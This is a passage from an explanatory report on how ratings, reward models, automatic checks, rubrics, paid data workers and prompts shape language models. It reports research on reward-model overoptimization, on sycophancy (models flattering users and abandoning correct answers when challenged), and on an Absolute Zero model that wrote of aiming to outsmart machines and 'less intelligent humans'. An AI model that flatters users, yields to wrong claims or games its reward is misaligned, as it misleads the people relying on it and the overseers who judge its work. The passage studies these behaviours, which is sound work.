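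Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. The divergence penalty acted like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score the model could reach at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Overoptimization also occurs without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that omit the reward model, such as the one Rafailov and colleagues proposed. Fresh human ratings help, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining the reward model on new feedback brings smaller gains each time. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points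 out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how many ratings a developer should buy.

The experiment may understate the problem with real raters, because the gold model always judged consistently, whereas OpenAI's contractors disagreed about a quarter of the time. The problem also occurs with AI judges. When Bai and colleagues trained their assistant for too long, it began adding phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to provocative prompts.

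### Flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with their mistakes. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five AI assistants. They also found that both people and reward models sometimes prefer a well-written flattering answer to a correct one, which made human ratings a likely cause.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the reweighting formula above to work out when ratings would have this effect. Optimisation makes agreeing with a user more common if the reward model scores it higher than correcting them, and less common if it scores it lower. For example, a customer who bought boots 60 days ago might wrongly insist that the shop accepts returns for 90 days. If the starting model agrees 20% of the time and β is 0.5, agreement rises to about 40% when agreeing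 scores 0.5 points more than correcting the customer, and falls to about 8% when it scores 0.5 points less.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models score agreement with a user's mistake higher than correction. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the questions. Best-of-*n* selection made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others.

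Human ratings lean slightly towards answers that agree with the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human comparisons. They took the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share in which people preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and it was often largest where the user was right. For moral claims that deserved correction, it was 23.4 points in a collection of votes from an open website and −2.3 in one from paid annotators in five countries, so the result depends heavily on who the raters are and how they are asked.

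Models seem to learn much of their flattery before they are trained on comparisons. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures of flattery. After training on example answers alone, the models' flattery scores were already at least 92% of what they were after training on comparisons. Training on comparisons raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

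*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why earlier studies disagreed, by showing that they had measured two different habits. Pretrained models already defer to a claim in the prompt, and give more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. But they mostly stand by a correct answer when the user replies "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", whereas post-trained models often give in. The released models abandoned between 6% and 52% of their correct answers even on the fifth of questions where they were most certain. In one family of models, the habit of giving in was strongest after training on example answers, and training on comparisons reduced it. An assistant with this habit might give a refund to a customer it had wrongly refused, just because they objected, but it might also give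 one to the customer with the 60-day-old boots for the same reason.

All these open models are small, with 3 to 8 billion weights in the main experiments, and leading commercial models may behave differently. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's own account of a 2025 episode, in which the company attributed a change for the worse to giving short-term user preferences too much weight. Some of the example answers may also have come from models that had learned from ratings, in which case the raters' influence would have been indirect.

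Replacing human raters with AI judges does not remove the risk of rewarding flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to make a judge reward flattery, including empathy and social harmony, and trained a small model with judges that either stressed or played down each value. Stressing the values raised the model's inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points compared with playing them down.

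Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training data may contribute more to flattery than human preferences do. If so, the fact that people reward flattery does not fully excuse developers. A developer that picks flattering example answers has chosen that behaviour, whatever its raters go on to prefer.

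## How tests and marking guides written by people train a model

Some tasks need no reward model because software can check the result directly, for instance by comparing a model's answer to a maths problem with the known answer. Someone first has to supply the problem and its answer, but a computer can then mark millions of attempts without further help.

### Attempts, checks and updates

In training on verifiable rewards, the model makes several attempts at a task. An automatic check scores each one, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. A developer could train the refund assistant this way in a simulated shop, where software checks after each conversation whether the order database shows a refund for the 38-day-old boots.

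One widely used algorithm compares each attempt with the others at the same task. It gives each a group-relative advantage, which sets the direction and strength of the update:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets −0.58. If only one attempt succeeds, it gets +2.65, so a rare success has more influence.

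If all eight attempts at a task fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the task. A model with a 50% chance of solving a problem will almost always produce a mix of successes and failures, but one with a 0.1% chance will fail all eight attempts 99% of the time. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model fails every attempt on the very problems that could extend what it can do.

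Choosing tasks of the right difficulty is therefore a separate contribution, and the right difficulty changes as the model improves. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-weight model on about 7,500 maths problems, going through the set 20 times. The share of problems it solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%, so it had little left to learn from most of the set.

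Software can now do much of the sorting of problems by difficulty. Cai and colleagues let a model try each problem up to 256 times and graded the problem by how soon the first correct answer appeared. They used these grades to choose the range of difficulty for the next round of training. But sorting doesn't produce new problems. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes companies that pay people to write "stumpers", requests that current models fail. One worker said writing them sounds easy but is really hard.

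### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known demonstration of this kind of training is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek trained a pretrained model with 671 billion weights further, without example answers or a reward model. The prompt asked the model to write its reasoning first and its answer second, in separate labelled sections. Half the reward was for following this format and half for a correct answer. At each of 10,400 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, so software marked over five million attempts.

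The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult US mathematics contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%, well above the average human contestant. The model's answers grew longer during training. It also increasingly went back over its own work, often after writing "wait", though no example at this stage had shown it how to do so.

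DeepSeek concludes that such training needs hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computation more than large-scale human annotation. Most of the questions still came from people. The company's reasoning data included 26,000 mathematics questions from exams and contests, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems, some of them machine-made. In another 8,000 tasks, the model had to repair faults from real software projects, and the repaired code had to pass tests. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to tell whether they are correct.

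People had also written most of the web pages and e-books used in pretraining. DeepSeek says the mathematics and code in this text enabled the model to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. Some web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models, so the model may have learned some things indirectly from other AI systems.

R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English and was weak at writing and general questions. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more conversational style, another model rewrote more examples in the same way, and people checked the results. Training on these examples cut the AIME score to 59.0%, which DeepSeek attributes to how few there were. Later stages raised it to 79.8%, barely above R1-Zero's score. But on a test of following instructions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3%, compared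 with 46.6% for R1-Zero. The automatic checks had already produced most of the mathematical skill, and the later work by people and models mainly made the system more usable.

### Marking guides for work without an answer key

No program can run a financial analysis and report that it is good. According to the 凤凰网 article, AI companies have responded by paying professionals to write detailed standards for good work in their fields. The article mentions an exercise about a fictional mining company that is considering whether to enter the data-centre business. A rubric for that analysis might look like this (the criteria and the two analyses are invented):

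| Criterion | Weight | Analysis A | Analysis B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates the expected return from the figures supplied | 1.0 (essential) | yes | yes |
| Compares the return with the cost of borrowing | 1.0 (essential) | no | yes |
| Tests the result against a higher electricity price | 0.7 (important) | yes | yes |
| Puts the recommendation in the first paragraph | 0.3 (optional) | yes | no |
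| Avoids counting unsigned contracts as certain revenue | 0.9 (pitfall) | yes | no |

The weights come from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025). An AI judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria. Analysis A gets 2.9 / 3.9 = 0.74 and analysis B gets 2.7 / 3.9 = 0.69. Training would therefore favour A, even though A doesn't address whether the project earns more than the borrowed money costs. An expert who found that absurd would have to change the weights. These scores then go into the same advantage formula as before. A verifiable reward is the special case where the rubric has a single criterion that software can check exactly.

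Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than adding up fixed weights, but it's harder to see why an answer got its score. Using one generic list of criteria for every question worked less well than using rubrics written for each question.

They then compared ways of training a model with 7 billion weights to answer health questions. The test came from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with marking guides written by physicians. When the judge scored each answer without a marking guide, the trained model got 23.9%. AI-written guides raised this to 32.0%. When the AI system that wrote the guides was also given a reference answer, the model got 35.9%, about the same as the 34.8% from human-written guides.

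The results from Gunjal and colleagues suggest that human guidance is less crucial than they conclude. AI-written rubrics gained 8.1 points without a reference answer and only another 3.9 with one. A model can evidently do much of the rubric writing, at least in a field as well documented as medicine. But physicians wrote the rubrics for the final test, so people still defined what counted as a good answer.

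Rubrics can also help where an answer key exists. A check on the final answer accepts a correct number even if the model reached it by bad reasoning. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise such reasoning. It also reports an experiment in which combining automatic checks for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

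### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Researchers disagree, as they do about human ratings, on whether this training creates abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. They often study the question with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. For independent attempts that each succeed with probability *p*,

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If *p* is 2%, 64 attempts give a 73% chance of at least one success. Researchers score a whole test by averaging pass@*k* over its problems.

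Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@64 at the same time. Suppose a model solves one problem in 20% of attempts and another in 2%. Its average pass@1 is 11% and its average pass@64 is about 86%. If training raises its success rate on the first problem to 90% but leaves it unable to solve the second, average pass@1 rises to 45% and average pass@64 falls to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the models they started from overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a starting model with 32 billion weights led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Each starting model could solve nearly all the problems that its trained version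 could.

With so many attempts, a model might guess an answer without solving the problem. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning on the hardest problems the models had solved in one set. The starting model had answered 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. Guessing is also unlikely to explain success in programming, where a solution has to pass many tests. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, raised performance at every number of attempts, so it did seem to add new ways of reasoning.

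Liu and colleagues replied in 2025 that much longer training with a method called ProRL extends what a model can solve. Chen and colleagues question pass@*k* as evidence. A model that solves a problem in one of eight attempts will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256, so more training on that problem can hardly raise its pass@256. That training can still make the model's answers less varied, which lowers pass@256 on other problems. When Chen and colleagues tracked individual problems during ordinary training, some that the starting model had failed 256 times became solvable, but a larger number that it had solved became unsolvable.

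They then trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts. This was possible because their method scores each failure as −1 without subtracting the group mean, so the model learns to avoid its failed attempts. Pass@256 rose above the starting model's on two difficult tests. A refined version raised it from 53.3% to 63.3% on the 2025 AIME, which is only three more problems out of 30, and by at most 0.4 points on the other three tests. Also, 256 failures don't prove that a model can't solve a problem, because a model with a 0.1% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time.

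Cai and colleagues got a larger effect. Averaged across five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, ordinary training lowered pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points, while their method raised it by 9.8. They chose problems by difficulty and added a few solutions from an AI teacher, about 20 in each of three rounds. This shows that a little outside help can improve results a lot, but it is only weak evidence against Yue and colleagues, who had already found that learning from a stronger model adds something new.

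The broadest test so far supports Yue and colleagues. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 publicly released models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion weights, with the models they started from. Yang divided each gain into three parts: finishing before the length limit, being right more often, and solving problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts. The third part never added more than 2.1 percentage points. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and only about five (3.5%) held up.

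Under tight length limits, most of the change came from whether a model finished its answer within the limit. For a later version of ProRL, this accounted for the whole gain on physics at the limit used in its training. But Yang tested only physics and mathematics, and the starting models had already learned to write long chains of reasoning, so prolonged training may add more in other subjects or with other starting models.

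Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked at which words training changes. They compared a model with 4 billion weights, which solved 10.0% of 120 AIME problems on a single attempt, with a trained version that solved 19.3%. They then let the untrained model write, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. This happened at about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the untrained model begin with "Alright", with no other changes, recovered 35% of the gain.

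A few changed words could still reflect a real skill, because each one affects everything the model writes afterwards. When Zhang and colleagues used the untrained model's most likely token at the same points, most of the later benefit disappeared. So the trained model's choices did more than make the output less random.

Other evidence is mixed. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes a model's final outputs but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. *LUMOS* (2026) suggests that training on verifiable rewards builds genuine reasoning ability in smaller models but only helps larger ones find good answers in fewer attempts.

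On balance, the standard method seems mainly to make small and medium-sized models more reliable at things they could already sometimes do. That can still matter a lot on long tasks. Suppose a task has 200 steps, and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed about once in 1.4 billion attempts, while one that is right 99% of the time will succeed in 13% of attempts. The first model could already do each step, but for practical purposes only the second can do the whole task. The studies above mostly use short problems and at most a few hundred attempts, so they provide little evidence about long tasks like this.

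### Models that set their own tasks

A model may also be able to write the tasks that software marks. DeepSeek had one of its models do part of this work, writing programs that generated candidate tests for 7,655 problems from two programming-contest sites, which don't publish all their tests. DeepSeek removed tests that contradicted correct submissions and kept ones that exposed errors in incorrect submissions. People had set the problems and presumably written most of the submissions used to check the tests.

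Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, went further and trained a model without any outside problems or answers. The model proposes its own tasks and solves them. Each task involves a short program, its input and its output. The model must predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples. A Python interpreter runs each proposed program to establish the right answer, and later checks the model's solution.

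The model earns rewards for proposing tasks as well as for solving them. If it solves a proposed task in a fraction *s* of its attempts, the proposal earns 1 − *s*, or nothing if *s* is 0 or 1. A task solved in one of eight attempts earns 0.875, and one solved in seven of eight earns 0.125. Zhao and colleagues say that this favours moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest reward to tasks that the model rarely solves.

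This training raised the average score of a programming model with 7 billion weights from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics tests and from 56.6% to 61.6% on programming tests. Its overall average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 curated problems. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded the model only for solving problems, not for proposing them. Its score was only 1.4 points lower, so learning to choose the difficulty contributed less than one might expect from the advantage formula.

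The "zero" in the title refers only to this stage of training. The model had already gone through pretraining, and better starting models gained more. Zhao and colleagues designed the three kinds of task, wrote the prompts, and listed software packages that proposed programs must not use. They also chose Python to judge answers and measured success on tests people had created. They say that such systems still need oversight, partly because one of their models wrote during a task that its aim was to "outsmart" intelligent machines and "less intelligent humans".

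By 2026, researchers were also trying to automate the standards for open-ended work. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) cites a method called EvoLM, in which a model and the rubrics that grade it evolve together. Without some outside standard, the two could drift away from what people want while the scores kept rising. Running a program in Python can supply such a standard for its output. A refund assistant could generate thousands of its own practice customers, but checking its decisions would still require the shop's 45-day rule.

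## The people paid to supply ratings, examples and tests

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT. The industry that supplies such workers is now far larger. AI laboratories spent over $10 billion on training data in 2025, according to rough estimates from investors and industry insiders in The Verge's article *Feeding the machine*. About five companies accounted for most of the spending.

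### From laboratory to worker

A laboratory typically places an order when it finds that its model is weak at something, such as chemistry. It pays a data company to find chemists, who produce a batch of material and then wait while the laboratory trains on it and checks the effect. The next order may ask for harder tasks, or only for organic chemists. If the new tasks take longer than the data company estimated, the company cuts pay or tells people to work faster. People across the industry described this pattern to Josh Dzieza, who interviewed more than 30 workers for *You Could Be Next* (2026), reposted online as *你可能會是下個目標*.

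The work is split among several people. One writes a prompt and a rubric, another checks the rubric, and others use it to grade a model's answers or write an ideal answer. Some also write out every step of their reasoning, in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself, for a model to learn from.

The industry started with much simpler jobs. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005, let researchers pay people pennies to label pictures. For one Stanford project, about 49,000 people in 167 countries labelled 3.2 million images, according to *Development of AI* (Rani, Gobel and Dhir, 2024). Scale AI later organised hundreds of thousands of workers, some of whom drew boxes around stop signs for self-driving cars. Chatbots then created demand for people who could judge a paragraph, and Surge AI became a major supplier, paying around $30 an hour.

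As the chatbots improved, judging them took more expertise. In early 2024, Scale asked Mercor, then a young recruitment company, for 1,200 software engineers. Mercor soon began selling to the laboratories directly, and now recruits lawyers, doctors and bankers as well. An expert can easily spend ten hours on one rubric, and people in the industry told The Verge that laboratories order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a single training run. At ten hours each, 100,000 rubrics would take a million hours, or about 500 years of full-time work for one person.

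### How many people there are

Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, while its chief executive writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that its network has more than five million experts. The company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026 and pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. That is about $16 million a week to contractors, or roughly $525 each for 30,000 people but only $3 each for five million, so most of the five million must earn little or nothing in a given week. Even the 30,000 seem to work part-time on average, since $525 is about ten hours' pay at $50 an hour.

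Scale claims more than 700,000 graduates, though this may be the number who have signed up. AFP (2025) puts the number of data workers worldwide in the millions, without giving an exact count.

Advertised pay can be very high. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering that rate to civil rights attorneys. The data company Labelbox says about 20% of its contractors earn over $90 an hour, according to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog. These figures come from companies that want to attract experts, and they don't show how many hours of work a person gets.

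### What workers report

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the technology workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and in-depth interviews with 15. The sample is small and both organisations campaign on these workers' behalf, so the percentages describe the respondents better than they describe the whole workforce.

The International Labour Organization (ILO) surveyed workers in India and Kenya in 2022–23. Some found small jobs on online platforms, and others worked for outsourcing companies. Both Rani and colleagues and Rani and Williams report the results, but neither gives the number of people surveyed. The table shows hourly pay in US dollars from the US study and from Rani and colleagues.

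| Workers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| United States | not given | 15.0 |
| India, online platforms | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| India, outsourcing companies | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Kenya, online platforms | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Kenya, outsourcing companies | 1.1 | 1.1 |

On Indian platforms, a few high earners raise mean earnings to more than twice the median. About half the workers in both countries had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, but the work seldom used their training. One woman who labelled CT scans relied on the biology she had learned at school. The ILO surveys mostly predate the rush to hire professionals, so they contain little information on what a lawyer earns for writing rubrics.

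In the US study, the median respondent worked 29 paid hours a week, which at $15 an hour comes to $22,620 a year. Two-thirds of respondents also spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid for this time. Eight unpaid hours on top of the 29 paid ones would lower a worker's hourly earnings to $11.76. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance.

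Professionals face similar insecurity at higher rates of pay. About 5,000 people were tagging Instagram videos for Mercor at $21 an hour when the company ended the project in November 2025. It then invited them to do the same job for $16 an hour. Software on Mercor workers' computers tracks their time to the second, and some told Dzieza they turned it off and worked unpaid to meet their targets. A Mercor spokesperson replied that project work can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. Some workers do well, including a playwright who was making $10,000 a month.

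More than 1,000 people in Kenya lost their jobs when Meta ended its contract with the outsourcing company Sama. Around that time, WageIndicator and a local workers' association surveyed 57 Kenyan data workers for *Life After Meta* (2026). Nine in ten were worried about their future and six in ten found the work mentally exhausting, though a voluntary survey during mass layoffs probably overstates the usual level of worry.

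Some of the work is directly harmful. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan labeller, told AFP that workers had to zoom in on dead people's wounds to outline them, without mental health support. Rani and Williams describe insomnia and panic attacks among Kenyan workers, and content moderators who must finish a task every 50 seconds. Confidentiality agreements can worsen the harm by restricting workers to company-approved doctors. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* cites a 2025 survey in which 76 workers from Colombia, Ghana and Kenya reported 60 incidents of psychological harm. A survey this small can show that the harm happens, but not how common it is. In the US study, only 23% of respondents had health insurance from their employer.

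### Hidden makers or a replaceable input

Rani and Williams see these workers as the hidden support of systems that companies sell as autonomous. Foody also writes that "AI is only as useful as the human expertise behind it", although his company, Mercor, sells that expertise. The laboratories' spending is better evidence of the workers' importance, because in 2025 they were paying more than ever for human data. The computer scientist Daniel Kang told The Verge that if the laboratories were right about where AI is heading, their need for this data would fall as performance rose.

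However, a particular contribution often loses its value quickly. A linguistics expert told The Information in 2025 that they used to think of three or four tasks a week that OpenAI's o3 could not do, but could think of only one or two for GPT-5. Dzieza interviewed a linguistics graduate who had a similar experience. The graduate's project then ended, and they had found no work for five months. Models can also do some of the work, as Gunjal and colleagues showed with AI-written health rubrics.

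Some of the data sold as human work may already come from AI models. One retail expert, struggling to write requests that a model would handle badly, asked two chatbots for help and then used a third to make the result sound more human. Data companies forbid this because they sell verified human expertise.

Demand for professionals is still rising. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 exceeded its revenue for all of 2025, and about 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products. Investors valued the company at $10 billion in October 2025 and $20 billion in November 2026. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor hopes to sell to Chinese developers too. Part of this growth may be business that Scale lost, since several laboratories left Scale after Meta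 bought 49% of it. But the laboratories probably would not pay so much for work that their own models could do equally well.

The outlook for cheaper labelling is worse. The market value of Appen, an older data company, fell from $4.3 billion in August 2020 to less than $130 million in late 2025. Neither that fall nor the Kenyan layoffs prove that machines took over the work. Appen got 80% of its revenue from five clients, so losing one could ruin it, and Meta may have moved its work elsewhere.

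Total demand can rise while most individual tasks become obsolete, if laboratories keep moving on to new ones. Foody counts more than 800 occupations in the United States, each with work on which nobody has yet tested the models. The growth could continue for years, or end fairly soon if models learn to transfer skills from one field to another. A writer at The Information suspects the data companies' boom may soon pass. Mercor expects foundation-model companies to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, but mainly because it plans to sell more to other businesses.

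The evidence supports the view that training depends fairly strongly on data workers, above all in fields where software cannot check the answers. That doesn't make them the main source of a model's intelligence. The price a laboratory pays for a batch of rubrics reflects how much the batch adds to a model that has already learned from trillions of words, and the same rubrics would do little for a model that had not. Workers whom the company could easily replace still contribute, because it needs someone to do the job.

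### What data workers can answer for

Data workers shape what a model does but know very little about it. Mercor's managers refer to the customer only as "the client", and workers who discover its name are not allowed to tell even their colleagues. One man listens to recordings at a tenth of normal speed and marks, to the millisecond, when each person starts and stops speaking. He assumes this will help chatbots hold a conversation, but nobody has told him what the work is for.

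Suppose a rater preferred short, firm replies to ones that checked the policy first, and the assistant in the boots example learned to reply that way. The rater helped cause the refusal, but could not have known that a shop would use the model to decide refunds, or how training would combine this choice with thousands of others. If the instructions asked for brevity, the rater was doing the job as instructed. It would be unreasonable to blame the rater for the customer's lost money.

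Raters are still responsible for reading both replies, following the instructions and doing the work themselves. Someone who clicks at random is cheating the data company and may be harming people who later rely on the model. Even then, working conditions affect how much the rater is to blame. The retail expert turned to chatbots after Mercor cut the target time for a task from eight hours to three and a half. In the US study, 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. When impossible targets lead to careless labels, most of the blame belongs to whoever set the targets.

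Some workers do have an idea of the consequences. In the same study, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. That gives them a moral reason to consider refusing, but a single refusal achieves little when thousands of others are waiting for the task, and it can harm the worker who refuses. One lawsuit alleges that a Mercor worker discovered only after accepting a project that it involved recording sexually explicit scripts, and risked losing access to the platform by dropping it.

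Secrecy also makes the laboratory responsible for more. A laboratory may have good commercial reasons to hide its plans, but it then can't expect workers to notice that an instruction will cause trouble in a particular product, so it has to check for that itself. Matthew McMullen, an executive in the industry, told Dzieza that secrecy also holds down pay, because workers can't demand what they are worth without proof of what they have done.

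### What they are owed

Data workers are owed safe work and fair pay regardless of how much of a model's intelligence comes from them. A person who spends the day outlining wounds needs psychological support even if a model could do the job next year. Rani and Williams want legal limits on exposure to traumatic material. They also want workers to have round-the-clock access to independent mental health professionals during the job and for at least two years afterwards, because post-traumatic stress can appear late. Under their proposals, workers could also flag unclear material without losing pay. This would probably improve the data, and it would make workers slightly more responsible for it, since they could act on their doubts.

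To make such standards enforceable, Rani and Williams would require AI companies to disclose where their training data come from and to accept independent audits. Outside scrutiny can expose shortcomings, as it did when Sama invited Fairwork (2025), an Oxford-based project, to assess its East African operations in 2023 and initially received no points.

A share of the profits is harder to justify without knowing how much each person contributed. Individual ratings are about as hard to trace through a model as individual web pages. A rubric is easier to trace because the data company knows who wrote it and the laboratory knows when it used it, so royalties would at least be practical. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects people who sell their data separately to undercut one another, and suggests union-like organisations that would own the data collectively. But organising is risky. SOMO cites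 media reports that after workers improving Google's Gemini models raised concerns about pay and conditions, GlobalLogic fired them.

The law is only starting to address data work. Kenya has no law on data labelling. In the United States, three class actions accuse Mercor of wrongly treating its workers as independent contractors, who have no right to overtime pay or paid leave. In June 2026 the ILO adopted a convention on decent work in the platform economy, as The Wire's *India Wants to Lead the AI Race* reports, but such conventions bind only the countries that ratify them. *Data Work in the ILO Platform Labor Convention*, written before the vote by Salim Wagner, Miceli and colleagues, traces data workers' problems both to their status as platform contractors and to the work itself. Changing their status could bring them sick pay and paid holidays, but they would still look at the same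 images and work for a client they could not name.

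## How much prompts, tools and surrounding software add

Data workers' contributions end up in a model's weights, which most users never change. A shop that buys access to a finished model influences it mainly through prompts, tools and other software, which can raise a mediocre test score to a perfect one.

### What a prompt changes

A language model calculates

P(next token | text so far; weights)

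A prompt changes the text from which the model predicts what is likely to come next, whereas training changes the model's weights.

Suppose again that half of all return policies give customers 30 days and one in eight gives them 45. With no information about the shop in the prompt, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of 30 days over 45. The scaffold then adds the shop's policy page, whose text is, say, 100 times as likely to appear if the shop allows 45 days as it is if the shop allows 30. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, the odds become 100 to 4, or 25 to 1, in favour of 45. Real models only approximate this calculation, largely through attention, a mechanism that lets the computation for each new token draw on earlier ones.

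The change lasts only while the text is in the prompt. The next conversation starts with the same weights, so if the scaffold leaves out the policy page, the assistant is again more likely to say 30 days. Example answers in a prompt work the same way, which is how a few well-chosen ones gave GPT-3 part of InstructGPT's advantage without any further training.

### Supplying knowledge and asking for it

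*The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (Germani and Spitale, 2026) distinguishes knowledge generation, where the user relies on the model for information, from knowledge injection, where the user supplies the information in the prompt. A customer who asks "Can I return boots after 38 days?" is using generation, while an employee who pastes in the policy page before asking the same question is using injection. The paper's example of injection is a physician who gives a model the current evidence on a treatment, including its risks and uncertainties, and asks for an explanation that patients can understand. Someone who knows little about the treatment and asks the model to explain it without supplying that evidence may not notice if the answer is incomplete.

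The physician provides most of the medical content, and the model provides the wording. The other user provides little more than the topic, and the content comes from the model's training text. Many prompts fall in between, as when a user asks the model to find primary sources with a search tool. Germani and Spitale count this as injection too, because the answer then rests on evidence that someone can check.

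They also argue that models only simulate knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with the new theorems that models have proved. Still, even a very capable model needs to get local facts, such as a shop's current return window, from outside. Similarly, participants in *From Prompting to Engineering* (2026), a study of prompting in software development, said that in their work a well-structured prompt can fail because it leaves out a project constraint or a convention that everyone in the organisation takes for granted.

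A prompt can also supply the conclusion. A user who asks for an "objective analysis" of why stricter migration controls improve social cohesion has already decided what the analysis will find. A shop that tells its assistant to keep refunds low has likewise chosen how to treat customers, even if the model writes every reply.

### Whether wording and roles still matter

The wording of a prompt used to matter a great deal. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems, which raised an OpenAI model's accuracy on one test from 17.7% to 78.7%. The phrase made the model write out its working, which it could already do but usually didn't.

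Meincke, Mollick and colleagues tested a similar request to think step by step on newer models in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), asking 198 graduate-level science questions 25 times each. Accuracy rose by about 13 percentage points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 12 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neither of which reasons at length by default. It rose by about 3 points for o3-mini and o4-mini, two OpenAI models trained to reason before answering, and fell by about 3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Developers have trained the newer models to reason step by step without being asked.

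Detailed instructions can even make a model perform worse. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) compared a simple request for step-by-step reasoning with a stricter set of rules on school-level maths problems. The rules raised GPT-4o's score from 93% to 97% but lowered GPT-5's from 96.4% to 94.0%. These are small differences on an easy test, but they suggest a prompt that helps one model may not help its successor.

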